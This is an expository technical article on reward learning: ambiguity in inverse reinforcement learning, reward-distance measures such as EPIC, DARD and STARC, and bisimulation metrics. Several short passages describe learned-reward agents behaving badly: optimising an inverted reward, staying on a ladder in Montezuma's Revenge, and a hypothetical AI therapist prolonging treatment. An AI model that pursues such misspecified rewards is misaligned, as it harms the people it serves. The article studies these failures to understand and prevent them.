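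This depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form. If someone turns right because the phone rang, we learn nothing about the rooms. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a source may seem less ambiguous because the assumptions about it are less realistic. In the extreme case, asking people directly for their reward function would leave no ambiguity, but it unrealistically assumes that they could answer.

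A better algorithm can't get around any of these limits, because anything computed from the data has at least the ambiguity of the data. Combining sources can reduce the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other doesn't. But most of the popular sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

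The results so far assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the reward. Nobody knows this exactly for people. Skalse and Abate work out which mistakes about this relationship are tolerable, which depends on the grade of agreement required.

A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator infers a reward function with the right optimal policies whenever the real demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. If the reward function must also order all policies correctly, the learner can be wrong only about the inverse temperature β. A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator tolerates no error under either standard.

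None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the corridor is so long that A lies seven steps from the hall, and a user with γ = 0.9 therefore goes to B. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 will underestimate the user's impatience and infer that A is worth at most about 5 per cent more than B, when it is worth 67 per cent more. Skalse and Abate point out that people seem to discount hyperbolically, which means that no single γ describes them.

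The models can also infer the wrong preferences when the demonstrator is mistaken about the dynamics. If a user wrongly believes that the left door in the lobby leads to C, and the observer assumes that the user knows the building, the observer will infer that the user prefers C to B. The user here makes the same mistake as the robot with the swapped labels.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in estimating the demonstrator's policy can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. This is probably less worrying than it sounds, because the proof uses rewards very close to zero, where the demonstrator is nearly indifferent between outcomes and a tiny error can reverse its apparent preference. Skalse and Abate consider such rewards unlikely and discuss excluding them. In practice, the error in the reward may also grow gradually as the model of the demonstrator gets worse. They cite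 experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them.

The same behaviour can also fit several accounts of how the demonstrator chooses. In the building, a user who always goes left might be a perfect planner who likes A best, a perfectly perverse planner who dislikes A most and always picks the worst option, or someone who goes left by habit and wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that simplicity, which might seem to favour the first explanation, doesn't settle which is right. In Skalse and Abate's summary of this impossibility result, a learner that prefers jointly simple pairs of reward and behavioural model will always face degenerate solutions like these.

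A perverse planner, which picks the worst option, is no harder to describe than one that picks the best, and putting a minus sign in front of a reward hardly makes the reward more complicated. Explaining the behaviour as a habit requires no reward at all.

This result is more damaging to the behavioural route than the earlier ones. Shaping and redistribution leave alternatives that agree with the true reward in the original environment, but the perverse planner's reward is the exact opposite of the perfect planner's. An AI system that inferred the perverse planner's reward and optimised it competently would do the worst thing possible. The result still allows assumptions beyond simplicity, such as that people usually choose what they say they want. It also applies to learning from a single stream of behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning how people choose from cases where their goals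 are already known.

### What more environments can settle

Observing a person in a single environment leaves their reward ambiguous, and the remedy is to watch the same person in others. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh split a person's reward into a lasting part θ, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known task reward R, such as points for parking. They call two lasting rewards θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent in all tasks if, for every environment and every R, θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies. They prove that θ and θ′ are equivalent in this sense only if they differ by a constant.

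Suppose that θ − θ′ is not constant, so it is larger in some state j than in some state i. Under the task reward R = −θ′, a person with θ′ gets zero everywhere and is indifferent between all policies, but a person with θ gets θ − θ′, which is higher in j than in i. If the only options in i are to stay there or move to j for good, staying is optimal for the person with θ′ but not for the person with θ. Conversely, adding a constant to θ in every state changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal.

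Each of the three changes from the policy-ordering theorem drops out because of a particular assumption:

- Rewards belong to single states. Shaping involves the scores of two states, so it fits this form only if all the scores are equal, and then it just adds a constant.
- The dynamics can be anything, and redistribution doesn't survive a change of odds.
- The task reward has a fixed and known size, which rules out scaling θ.

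Like Amin and Singh's earlier proof, this one assumes that the person acts optimally and that the set of states and actions is fixed. It also assumes that the discount factor is the same in all tasks.

A learner that can design the tasks needs only a few. It places the person in an environment where each state offers two actions, staying put or moving to a reference state worth zero, and it attaches a known bonus or penalty to staying. Whether the person stays shows whether θ in that state is above or below a known number. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for every state at once. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, however many states there are. However, nobody can rebuild a real setting such as a hospital or a city this way, and each demonstration has to reveal what the person would do in every state.

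In a more realistic setting, the learner takes tasks as they arrive rather than choosing them. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one if the loss exceeds a tolerance ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre, so the ellipsoid shrinks. With d + 1 states, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For the six states of the building and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 400 mistakes.

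The learner may never find the reward this way. If the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about θ. It then meets a behavioural standard on the tasks it is given but fails a structural one. If it reaches a point where no possible task could make it err by more than ε, however, its reward must be within ε of the true one in every state. The two standards therefore agree only at the end of a process that may never finish, and until then somebody has to keep checking the learner's policies.

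### Guarantees for new dynamics

Demanding every possible environment turns out to be excessive for experts who make errors of a known kind. For an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, a formula used by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, lists every compatible reward. If the reward depends only on state and action and stays the same over time, the formula becomes

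r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ·E[ν(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, E is the average over next states, and ν can give any number to each state. The ν terms are shaping again, averaged over the dynamics where the expert acted. A second environment yields a second formula with different averages, and the true reward has to satisfy both.

If the two dynamics differ enough, the reward is determined except for an added constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this finding to Cao and colleagues (2021), Rolland and colleagues (2022), and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024). A reward learned from only one environment still transfers to dynamics that depend on roughly the same aspects of the reward as the original dynamics.

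Demonstrations cost money, so Villin and colleagues study how to choose which environment dynamics to observe the expert in. Their learner can request demonstrations in any environment from a fixed list. It first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to whatever is still uncertain. If changing the reward in some direction would not change the expert's behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there cannot reveal that part of the reward.

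Once the first phase is over, the learner's worst loss across the list shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. It covers aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but affect behaviour in none of the listed ones.

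The experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions, and 100 demonstrations drawn from ten dynamics that differed to varying degrees. Scores were the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. A learner that chose its environments from the start scored 12.6, and one that took them in turn scored 19.6. With only a single environment, inferring a reward scored 24.4, which was worse than the 20.0 for copying the expert's actions. Having a reward to optimise was therefore no advantage in itself, because the parts of the reward that behaviour had left undetermined did more harm in new dynamics than copying did.

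In a second test with 100 mazes, a learner that chose which mazes to see solved needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. The learner that chose often asked for mazes that nobody could solve. These may be the most informative demonstrations for learning a reward, because an expert who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

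The learner without a first phase did best in the harder tests, even though the proof requires one, so the theory is evidently stricter than necessary there. But Villin and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming a small set of states, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and an expert whose randomness has a known form and level. If the expert falls short of that model, their bounds grow in proportion to the shortfall. This is a milder effect than in Skalse and Abate's results, but the setting is also narrower, and redistribution can't arise in it because rewards depend only on state and action.

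Demonstrations often come from just one environment, such as a test track, and the learned reward is used in one other, such as city streets. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The usual approach is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it in the new environment, which carries errors from the first stage directly into the second. Hao and colleagues solve both stages together, which removes the main effect of one kind of error, the failure of the estimated source values to fit the source dynamics. A simulation of sepsis treatment supported the advantage of solving them together.

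Their method doesn't remove the ambiguity. To make the reward unique, they fix its average in each state under some reference policy. If that average is zero and the reference policy picks each action with equal probability, the rule selects the same reward of 3.15 and −3.15 that sent the robot the wrong way when the hall's exits were swapped. The learner is guaranteed to do well by the normalised reward, but whether it does well by the expert's own reward depends on whether the normalisation happens to suit the expert.

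### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When no more data are available, one way to choose a policy is to prefer compatible rewards that have some plausible feature. Shehab and colleagues consider experts whose goals vary over time. In this setting ν can differ at every moment, and the ambiguity is even greater. They choose the compatible reward that changes least often and give an efficient algorithm that finds it exactly. This is an appeal to simplicity, but because the expert's way of choosing is known, it is safer than the one Armstrong and Mindermann criticise.

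Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three strategies. A learner can pick an arbitrary compatible reward, minimise its loss under the worst compatible reward, or minimise its average loss over all compatible rewards. They find the first too optimistic and the second often too cautious and hard to compute, so they favour the third.

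A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The learner only has to find that average, called the reward centroid, and plan with it. Suppose a robot has seen an expert go from the hall to A, and someone then locks the corridor. In effect, half of the compatible rewards rank B above C and half rank C above B, so the centroid values B and C equally. A robot that tosses a coin in the lobby to choose between them gets 2.7 on average, whereas it would get 5.4 by planning with the true reward and nothing by planning with the A, C, B reward.

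Choosing how to weight the rewards is difficult. Lazzati and Metelli prove that weighting every reward between −1 and 1 equally can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive, even though it seems neutral. They replace this uniform weighting with one that makes all the relevant policies equally likely, which gives the centroid a simple form. For a perfect expert, the centroid assigns 1 to the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 to any other action. For an expert who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, the centroid's reward for each action is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action.

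Planning with these centroids in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward. In other environments, the resulting policy mostly repeats the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a grid where the arrow actions were reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right, and the learner replayed the expert's actions as far as it could. If the expert had been pressing "right" to reach something on the right, this would move the learner away from it. The learner has to rely on Lazzati and Metelli's weighting when the environment changes, but they note that the weighting may then favour some policies over others.

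## Distances between reward functions and the guarantees they give

A learned reward is almost never exactly equivalent to the true one, so a developer needs to know how far apart the two are and how much regret the gap could cause. Researchers have defined distances between reward functions and tried to prove that a small distance guarantees low regret. Such a proof would let a developer learn something about behaviour from the reward's values, without training a policy.

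Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true reward requires access to the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distances as particularly suitable when a data set contains true rewards. Gleave and colleagues say this is rare outside benchmarks. When the true reward is unavailable, they suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards from different training methods is more likely to be correct.

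### Why ordinary distance fails

The obvious way to measure the distance between two reward functions is to treat each as a list of numbers, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this distance can be large when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour and small when they lead to different behaviour. In the building with three rooms, the true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0. Multiplying them by 100 gives 1,000, 600 and 0, which is about 1,155 away from the original, though no robot would act differently. The rewards 0.1, 0.06 and 0 are only 0.23 away from −0.1, −0.06 and 0, but the robot would go to A under the first set and to C under the second.

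Potential shaping causes the same problem. Giving the corridor a score of 5 moves the reward function by 6.7 on this measure without changing which policies are best.

A better distance would be zero whenever two rewards are interchangeable. Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for distances that are zero only between identical things, so what we want here is a pseudometric. A pseudometric d satisfies three conditions:

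- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The distance may also be zero for two different reward functions. The last condition, the triangle inequality, is useful when the true reward takes a lot of resources to consult. A developer can consult it once to build a stand-in within 0.05 of it. Any learned reward within 0.1 of the stand-in is then within 0.15 of the true reward.

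One way to fix the ordinary distance is to pick one standard representative from each set of equivalent rewards and compare the representatives. This works better than rescaling and shaping both rewards until they are as close as possible, which makes every distance zero because multiplying any reward by a tiny positive number shrinks it towards zero.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues do this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes shaping by converting each reward to a canonical form:

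C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state, drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. The formula takes the reward for a step from s to s′, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving s and the discounted average reward over all steps.

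The corridor example shows how this removes shaping. If the corridor again has a score of 5, the step from the hall into the corridor gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Every step out of the corridor loses 5, so the discounted average reward for leaving it falls by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the gain. The remaining changes to the averages cancel each other.

EPIC then measures how well the two canonical rewards correlate. If ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion and −1 when they move in exactly opposite ways, the Pearson distance is

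√((1 − ρ)/2)

This runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation, so scale drops out too.

Suppose the robot makes a single choice between A, B and C. The true rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the learned ones are 3, 1 and 2. Both lists average 2, so the deviations from the average are 1, 0, −1 and 1, −1, 0. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1, and the squares in each list add up to 2. The correlation is therefore 0.5, and the Pearson distance is also 0.5. The regret is 0 if A is available and 1 if it is removed.

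The correlation also depends on how much weight each step gets, which the user sets through a coverage distribution. If it leaves out C, the remaining values are 3 and 2 for one reward function and 3 and 1 for the other. Two pairs of numbers in the same order always correlate perfectly, so the distance falls to zero despite the error. A comparison of reward values can therefore miss the same errors as a comparison of behaviour if it covers the same few situations.

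Suppose that in the full building the robot earns a room's reward by entering it from anywhere. The canonical form then subtracts the average reward. With equal weight on every step, the A, C, B reward is a distance of 0.44 from the true reward, and the reward of 10, 1 and 0, which undervalues B, is 0.24 from it. Both have zero regret while the corridor works.

### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

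Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K reflects how well the coverage distribution covers the steps that matter. For every step, K times the weight of that step must be at least the probability that an optimal policy, for either reward, takes it at any given moment. If the robot often takes a step that the coverage distribution almost ignores, K is huge and the guarantee is worthless.

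The guarantee holds for any starting point and any transition dynamics, as long as the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. With finitely many states and actions, weighting every step equally always gives a finite K. So if the distance goes to zero, the regret does too, even in untried environments. Rollouts measure regret only in the environments where they are run, so they can't give this guarantee.

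However, the bound is very loose unless the distance is close to zero. The building has six states and two actions, so there are 72 combinations of state, action and next state, and K is 72. The bound therefore multiplies D by more than 50,000. Since the robot can't lose more than 9 on a trip from the hall, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.0002. A coverage distribution that resembles the optimal policies' behaviour would tighten the bound, but finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid.

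A large distance between two reward functions doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two reward functions for a three-by-three grid, which they call Path and Cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, the best route under both runs along the middle row. But under Cliff, a wrong step into the cliff carries a penalty of 4. If the agent is likely enough to slip, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, where the penalty is only 1. By a rough estimate, the top row is better once the chance of a fall exceeds one in four.

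The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, so they are not equivalent, although they would appear to be in rollouts on a dry floor. If the floor never becomes slippery, the difference does not reduce an optimal agent's return.

Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, then all policies earn the same on average and regret is always zero, however different the reward functions are. A distance that ignores the dynamics must therefore sometimes be large even though regret is zero.

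### DARD and steps that cannot happen

EPIC uses the rewards for all 72 of the building's combinations, although only six can occur before a trip ends. The others include jumping from room C to the corridor and going from the hall straight into A.

This is harmless if both rewards are hand-written formulas, but a learned reward model was not trained on most of these steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The model will output some number for this step, but the number is likely to be arbitrary. The EPIC distance could then be large even for a reward model that is accurate on every step the robot can take.

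Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, keeps the Pearson distance and changes the states that go into the averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. A model of the dynamics, which may itself be learned, supplies both. Shaping still cancels, and the robot could take most of the steps.

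The last term is an exception because it pairs S′ with an S″ that need not follow it. For the step from the hall to the corridor, S′ can be the corridor or the lobby, and S″ is room A. DARD therefore needs a reward for going from the lobby directly to A, through a wall. Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such steps are closer to possible ones than the steps EPIC uses.

DARD can still assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy the same way. Skalse and colleagues describe three states in a ring, where every action moves the agent to the next state. Two rewards are zero on all the possible steps and differ on the impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both, but their DARD distance is positive. Wulfe and colleagues also don't prove a regret bound for DARD, so a small distance comes with no proven limit on regret.

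DARD also works badly where neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, as when a robot arm moves in tiny increments and is rewarded more the closer it gets to its target. Subtracting the average reward of nearby steps then leaves little except the reward model's noise.

DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay about the same between training and use. This is reasonable for a robot arm, since the physics won't change, but less reasonable for a robot moving through a building where people lock doors. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that, without information about the dynamics, one could justifiably treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on impossible steps.

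### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, which are distances between rewards in one specific environment. A STARC metric first converts each reward to a canonical form that removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, the two additive changes that never affect the policy ordering in that environment. It then divides each result by its size to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two.

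There are several ways to do each step. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses the equivalent reward with the smallest sum of squares as the canonical form, scales it to length one, and takes half the ordinary distance, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Another canonical form is easier to estimate in large environments:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

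Here S′ follows the environment's real dynamics, and V(s) is the return a fixed policy would earn from s under the reward R. The result is how much better or worse an action is than the fixed policy's average action.

If the fixed policy tosses a coin in each state of the building, the canonical reward is the action-based one from the previous section, with 3.15 and −3.15 in the hall and 3 and −3 in the lobby. The canonical form of the A, C, B reward has the same values in the hall, but the two lobby values swap signs. After scaling, half the Euclidean distance between the two canonical rewards is 0.69.

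That figure is high for two rewards that both send the robot to A because STARC metrics concern every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones. Suppose the robot goes to A six times in ten and to B otherwise. This policy earns 7.56 on average under the true reward and 5.4 under the learned reward, which is also what the learned reward gives for always going to C. Training that moved the robot from the first policy to the second would therefore look harmless under the learned reward, but it would lose 84 per cent of the total gain possible in the building. This matters because real training often stops short of an optimal policy.

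Skalse and colleagues define two properties a distance d should have. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the learned one. The range of J₁ is the gap between the best and worst policies. Then d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (range of J₁) · d

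So a small distance guarantees that switching to any policy the learned reward favours can't lose much. And d is *complete* if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies like this has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (range of J₁) · d

A large distance guarantees that some switch between policies would lose a lot of reward. The main theorems show that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way.

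A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often it takes each step. Each reward function therefore points in some direction in the space of possible weights, and a better policy lies further along it. If two rewards point in nearly the same direction, policies that do well by one do well by the other. The larger the angle between them, the more return one can lose by following the wrong reward. Every STARC metric measures this angle, up to constant factors.

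Any two distances that are both sound and complete are then bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. If w is the worst-case loss as a share of the range, then L₁d₁ ≤ w because d₁ is complete, and w ≤ U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping the roles gives a limit in the other direction.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. This seems too strong because the theorem doesn't limit how large the constants are. If one distance can be up to 50 times another, they may rank a pair of learned rewards differently. In Skalse and colleagues' own experiments, the choice of norm affected how well the distance predicted regret.

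This is consistent with the argument that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because completeness concerns one environment at a time. In an environment where the agent's actions change nothing, a STARC metric gives any two state-based rewards a distance of zero.

### Is EPIC's regret bound the right one?

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. EPIC does have a regret bound, but it is relative to the size of the rewards. Soundness requires a bound relative to how much an agent can gain or lose, which may be far smaller.

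For example, suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0 or a gamble that leads to x or y with equal chance. The true reward is 101 for x and −99 for y, so the gamble is worth 1. The learned reward is 99 for x and −101 for y, which values the gamble at −1. An agent with the learned reward therefore declines the gamble and gives up the whole expected gain of 1. Yet the two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, with a Pearson distance of about 0.006. EPIC's bound still holds because a loss of 1 is small compared with rewards of around 100.

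If these odds are fixed, the criticism is right and the small distance is misleading. But if x becomes 60 per cent likely, the gamble is worth 21 under one reward and 19 under the other, and both agents take it. If y becomes 60 per cent likely, both decline. The two rewards lead to different choices only when the odds are very close to even, so a small distance is a fair summary for someone who doesn't know what the odds will be.

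EPIC can also overstate the difference between two reward functions that rank policies identically under all possible dynamics. Suppose the only rewarded action is pressing a button, which earns 1 if a light turns green and 0.01 if it turns red. A second reward function swaps the two numbers. Whatever the odds of green, pressing the button has a positive expected reward and is the only action that does, so both functions rank all policies in the same order. But shaping and scaling can't turn one function into the other, so EPIC gives them a distance greater than zero.

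### Choosing which steps to trust

The three distances differ mainly in how they treat steps that the system hasn't taken and may never take.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards it uses | All steps, possible or not | Mostly possible steps | Possible steps only |
| Dynamics it requires | None | The current ones, assumed to last | Those where the system will act |
| Does a small distance guarantee low regret? | Yes, under any dynamics, but loosely | Not proved | Yes, under those dynamics |
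| Does a large distance guarantee that some policy switch is costly? | No | No | Yes, under those dynamics |

EPIC includes impossible steps because they may become possible. If someone knocks a hole in the wall between the lobby and room A, the robot's choices will depend on its reward for going through, so an arbitrary learned value for that step becomes a defect in the learned objective. If the wall stays up, the value doesn't affect the robot's choices and only adds noise to the distance. We can't tell which case applies from the reward model alone.

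STARC avoids the noise but requires the right dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a meaningful limitation, because an evaluator can use the dynamics of the environment where the system will act, and only needs to sample from them. That works when the environment already exists and can be sampled, but it doesn't account for later changes. If someone locks the corridor next year, so that going left leaves the robot in the hall, the STARC distance of the A, C, B reward rises from 0.69 to almost 1.

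The jump can be much bigger. In the earlier example of a risky action, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 31 and −29 at even odds, so the STARC distance is 0. The shift of one percentage point that makes them favour opposite choices raises the distance to 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in dynamics can open such a gap between rewards that fit the same demonstrations. Their proof applies to any distance that is both sound and complete, because such a distance has to depend closely on the dynamics.

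A developer who expects only certain changes to the environment could list the possible environments, such as the building with each door locked in turn, and compute a STARC distance for each. The guarantee then covers only the environments on the list. Skalse and colleagues also discuss distances that, like EPIC, don't depend on the dynamics, and they prove a regret bound for all of these distances, which is also relative to the size of the rewards.

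Incomplete data cause a further difficulty. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares will take fewer than 400 of them. The usual estimate of EPIC's averages divides the sum of the rewards in the data by the number of steps in a complete dataset, which in effect treats missing rewards as zero. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show the effect with eight states and many shaped versions of one reward. EPIC's canonical form is the same for all of them when the data are complete, but it varies with a standard deviation of 7.4 when 77 per cent of the steps are missing, though the unshaped reward is only 1.

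Their own distance adds four more averages to the canonical form, chosen so that most of the steps it needs are likely to be in the data, and it gives an upper bound on regret. The proof that it copes better with missing data assumes that few steps that follow the real dynamics are missing. They also object to the amount of computation STARC needs. Working out V for a large environment takes repeated updates, much like training a policy, and these distances were supposed to make policy training unnecessary.

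### A small error with a large cost

The examples so far used errors of arbitrary shape. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study an error likely to arise in reward learning. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook more vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

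Their main example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to a middle state, which is useful only as a way to reach the goal. There it receives a reward of −1 and can stay or move on to the goal. At the goal it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

Let M be 1,000 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 steps in the common state for each visit to the goal. One round takes 102 steps and earns 999, or 9.8 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct for the common state and the goal but assigns 50 to the middle state instead of −1. Under this reward, always moving on earns 10.3 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 50. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there permanently and earns a true reward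 of −1 per step, the worst any policy can do.

The error is about 5 per cent of the range of the rewards. With equal weight on all steps, the EPIC distance between the true and learned rewards is 0.02. EPIC's bound holds but is far too loose to rule this out. The STARC distance, with a coin-tossing policy and a discount factor close to 1, is about 0.92.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for this environment. They say a learned reward conflates reward and value if, apart from scale and a constant, it is a weighted average of the true reward and the long-run value of being in each state. For any fixed positive weight on value, an agent that maximises the learned reward ends up with −1 per step when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

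The conflated reward differs from shaping, which is harmless, although both reward useful intermediate steps. Shaping subtracts a state's score when the agent leaves it and gives a small penalty for staying. The conflated reward gives the agent a positive reward at every step it spends in the middle state and never subtracts anything. Marklund and colleagues note that a learned reward equal to the optimal advantage, meaning how much worse each action is than the best one, would preserve the optimal policies. The optimal advantage subtracts the value of the current state.

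Learning from comparisons naturally produces this error. Suppose people comparing two short clips take into account where each clip ends. The standard method assumes that they count only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if each clip is a single step and there are unlimited data, the method recovers the value of each state instead of its reward, up to a constant. With longer clips, it recovers a mixture of the two. The earlier result that noisy comparisons determine almost everything about the reward therefore depends on people judging clips only by the rewards within them.

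This also weakens the case for trusting clusters of similar reward models. Models trained on the same people's choices under the same assumption would all overvalue the middle state, so they could agree closely and all be wrong.

How often this happens outside the example is an open question. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and it can easily keep returning to states that are useful but unrewarding in themselves. They point to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Similarly, a hypothetical AI therapist rewarded each time a patient resisted a compulsion for a minute might keep asking for one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would stop coming.

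The second feature is a fact about the dynamics, so a developer could easily miss it. Suppose that, during testing, the agent couldn't stay in the middle state and always moved on to the goal. Its only choice would be whether to leave the common state, and leaving is better under both rewards. The STARC distance would be 0 and the agent would behave perfectly, but neither would remain true if someone later gave the agent a way to stay in the middle state.

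## Bisimulation distances and what they demand of a learned objective

EPIC, DARD and STARC each reduce the comparison of two reward functions to one number, which can show that a learned reward is wrong but not where. Bisimulation compares states instead. Computer scientists developed it in the theory of concurrent processes to determine when one process can stand in for another. Researchers have since turned it into a distance, and one recent version can compare a true and a learned reward in each state.

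### Matching states

Suppose a vending machine takes a coin and then lets the customer press tea or coffee. A faulty copy takes the coin and then disables one of the two buttons at random. Both machines can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so a list of possible sequences doesn't distinguish them. But a customer who wants tea may find, after paying, that the faulty machine has disabled the tea button. Bisimulation distinguishes the machines because it requires every step of either machine to have a counterpart in the other, and the states they reach must match in the same way.

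Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, trace the idea to work by Milner in 1980 and Park in 1981. Larsen and Skou gave a probabilistic version in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to decision processes with rewards in 2003. Two states match in this version if, for every action,

- they give the same immediate reward, and
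- they have the same probability of leading into each group of matching states.

One can find the groups without circularity by starting with all states together and splitting them until nothing changes. In the building with three rooms, splitting by immediate reward gives three groups, because the corridor earns 10 whichever way the robot turns, the lobby earns 6 for left and 0 for right, and the other states earn nothing. The hall then splits from the rooms because it leads to the corridor and the lobby. Rooms A, B and C stay together because the trip is over in all of them. The robot earned different amounts for entering them, but matching depends only on what happens from a state onward.

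### From matching to distance

Even a small difference in probability prevents an exact match. Suppose the only action in state s leads to a prize worth 1 with probability 0.50 and otherwise to nothing, and the only action in state t does the same with probability 0.51. The two states don't match, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. People usually estimate such probabilities from data, so even equivalent states will rarely appear to match.

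Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

The first term is the gap in immediate reward, and c_R and c_T are weights. P(s, a) is the distribution of next states, and W is the Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, between two such distributions. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a unit of probability from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work.

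The distance d appears on both sides of the equation, so one solves it by setting every distance to zero, computing the right-hand side, putting the results back in and repeating. Each round accounts for one more future step, and the distances converge because c_T is less than 1. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they match.

Ferns and colleagues suggest weights of 1 − γ and γ. Later papers often use 1 and γ, which multiplies every distance by the same factor. The examples below also use these weights. States s and t are then 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009 apart, because only 0.01 of probability has to move from "nothing" to the prize.

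Ferns and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ. With these weights,

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

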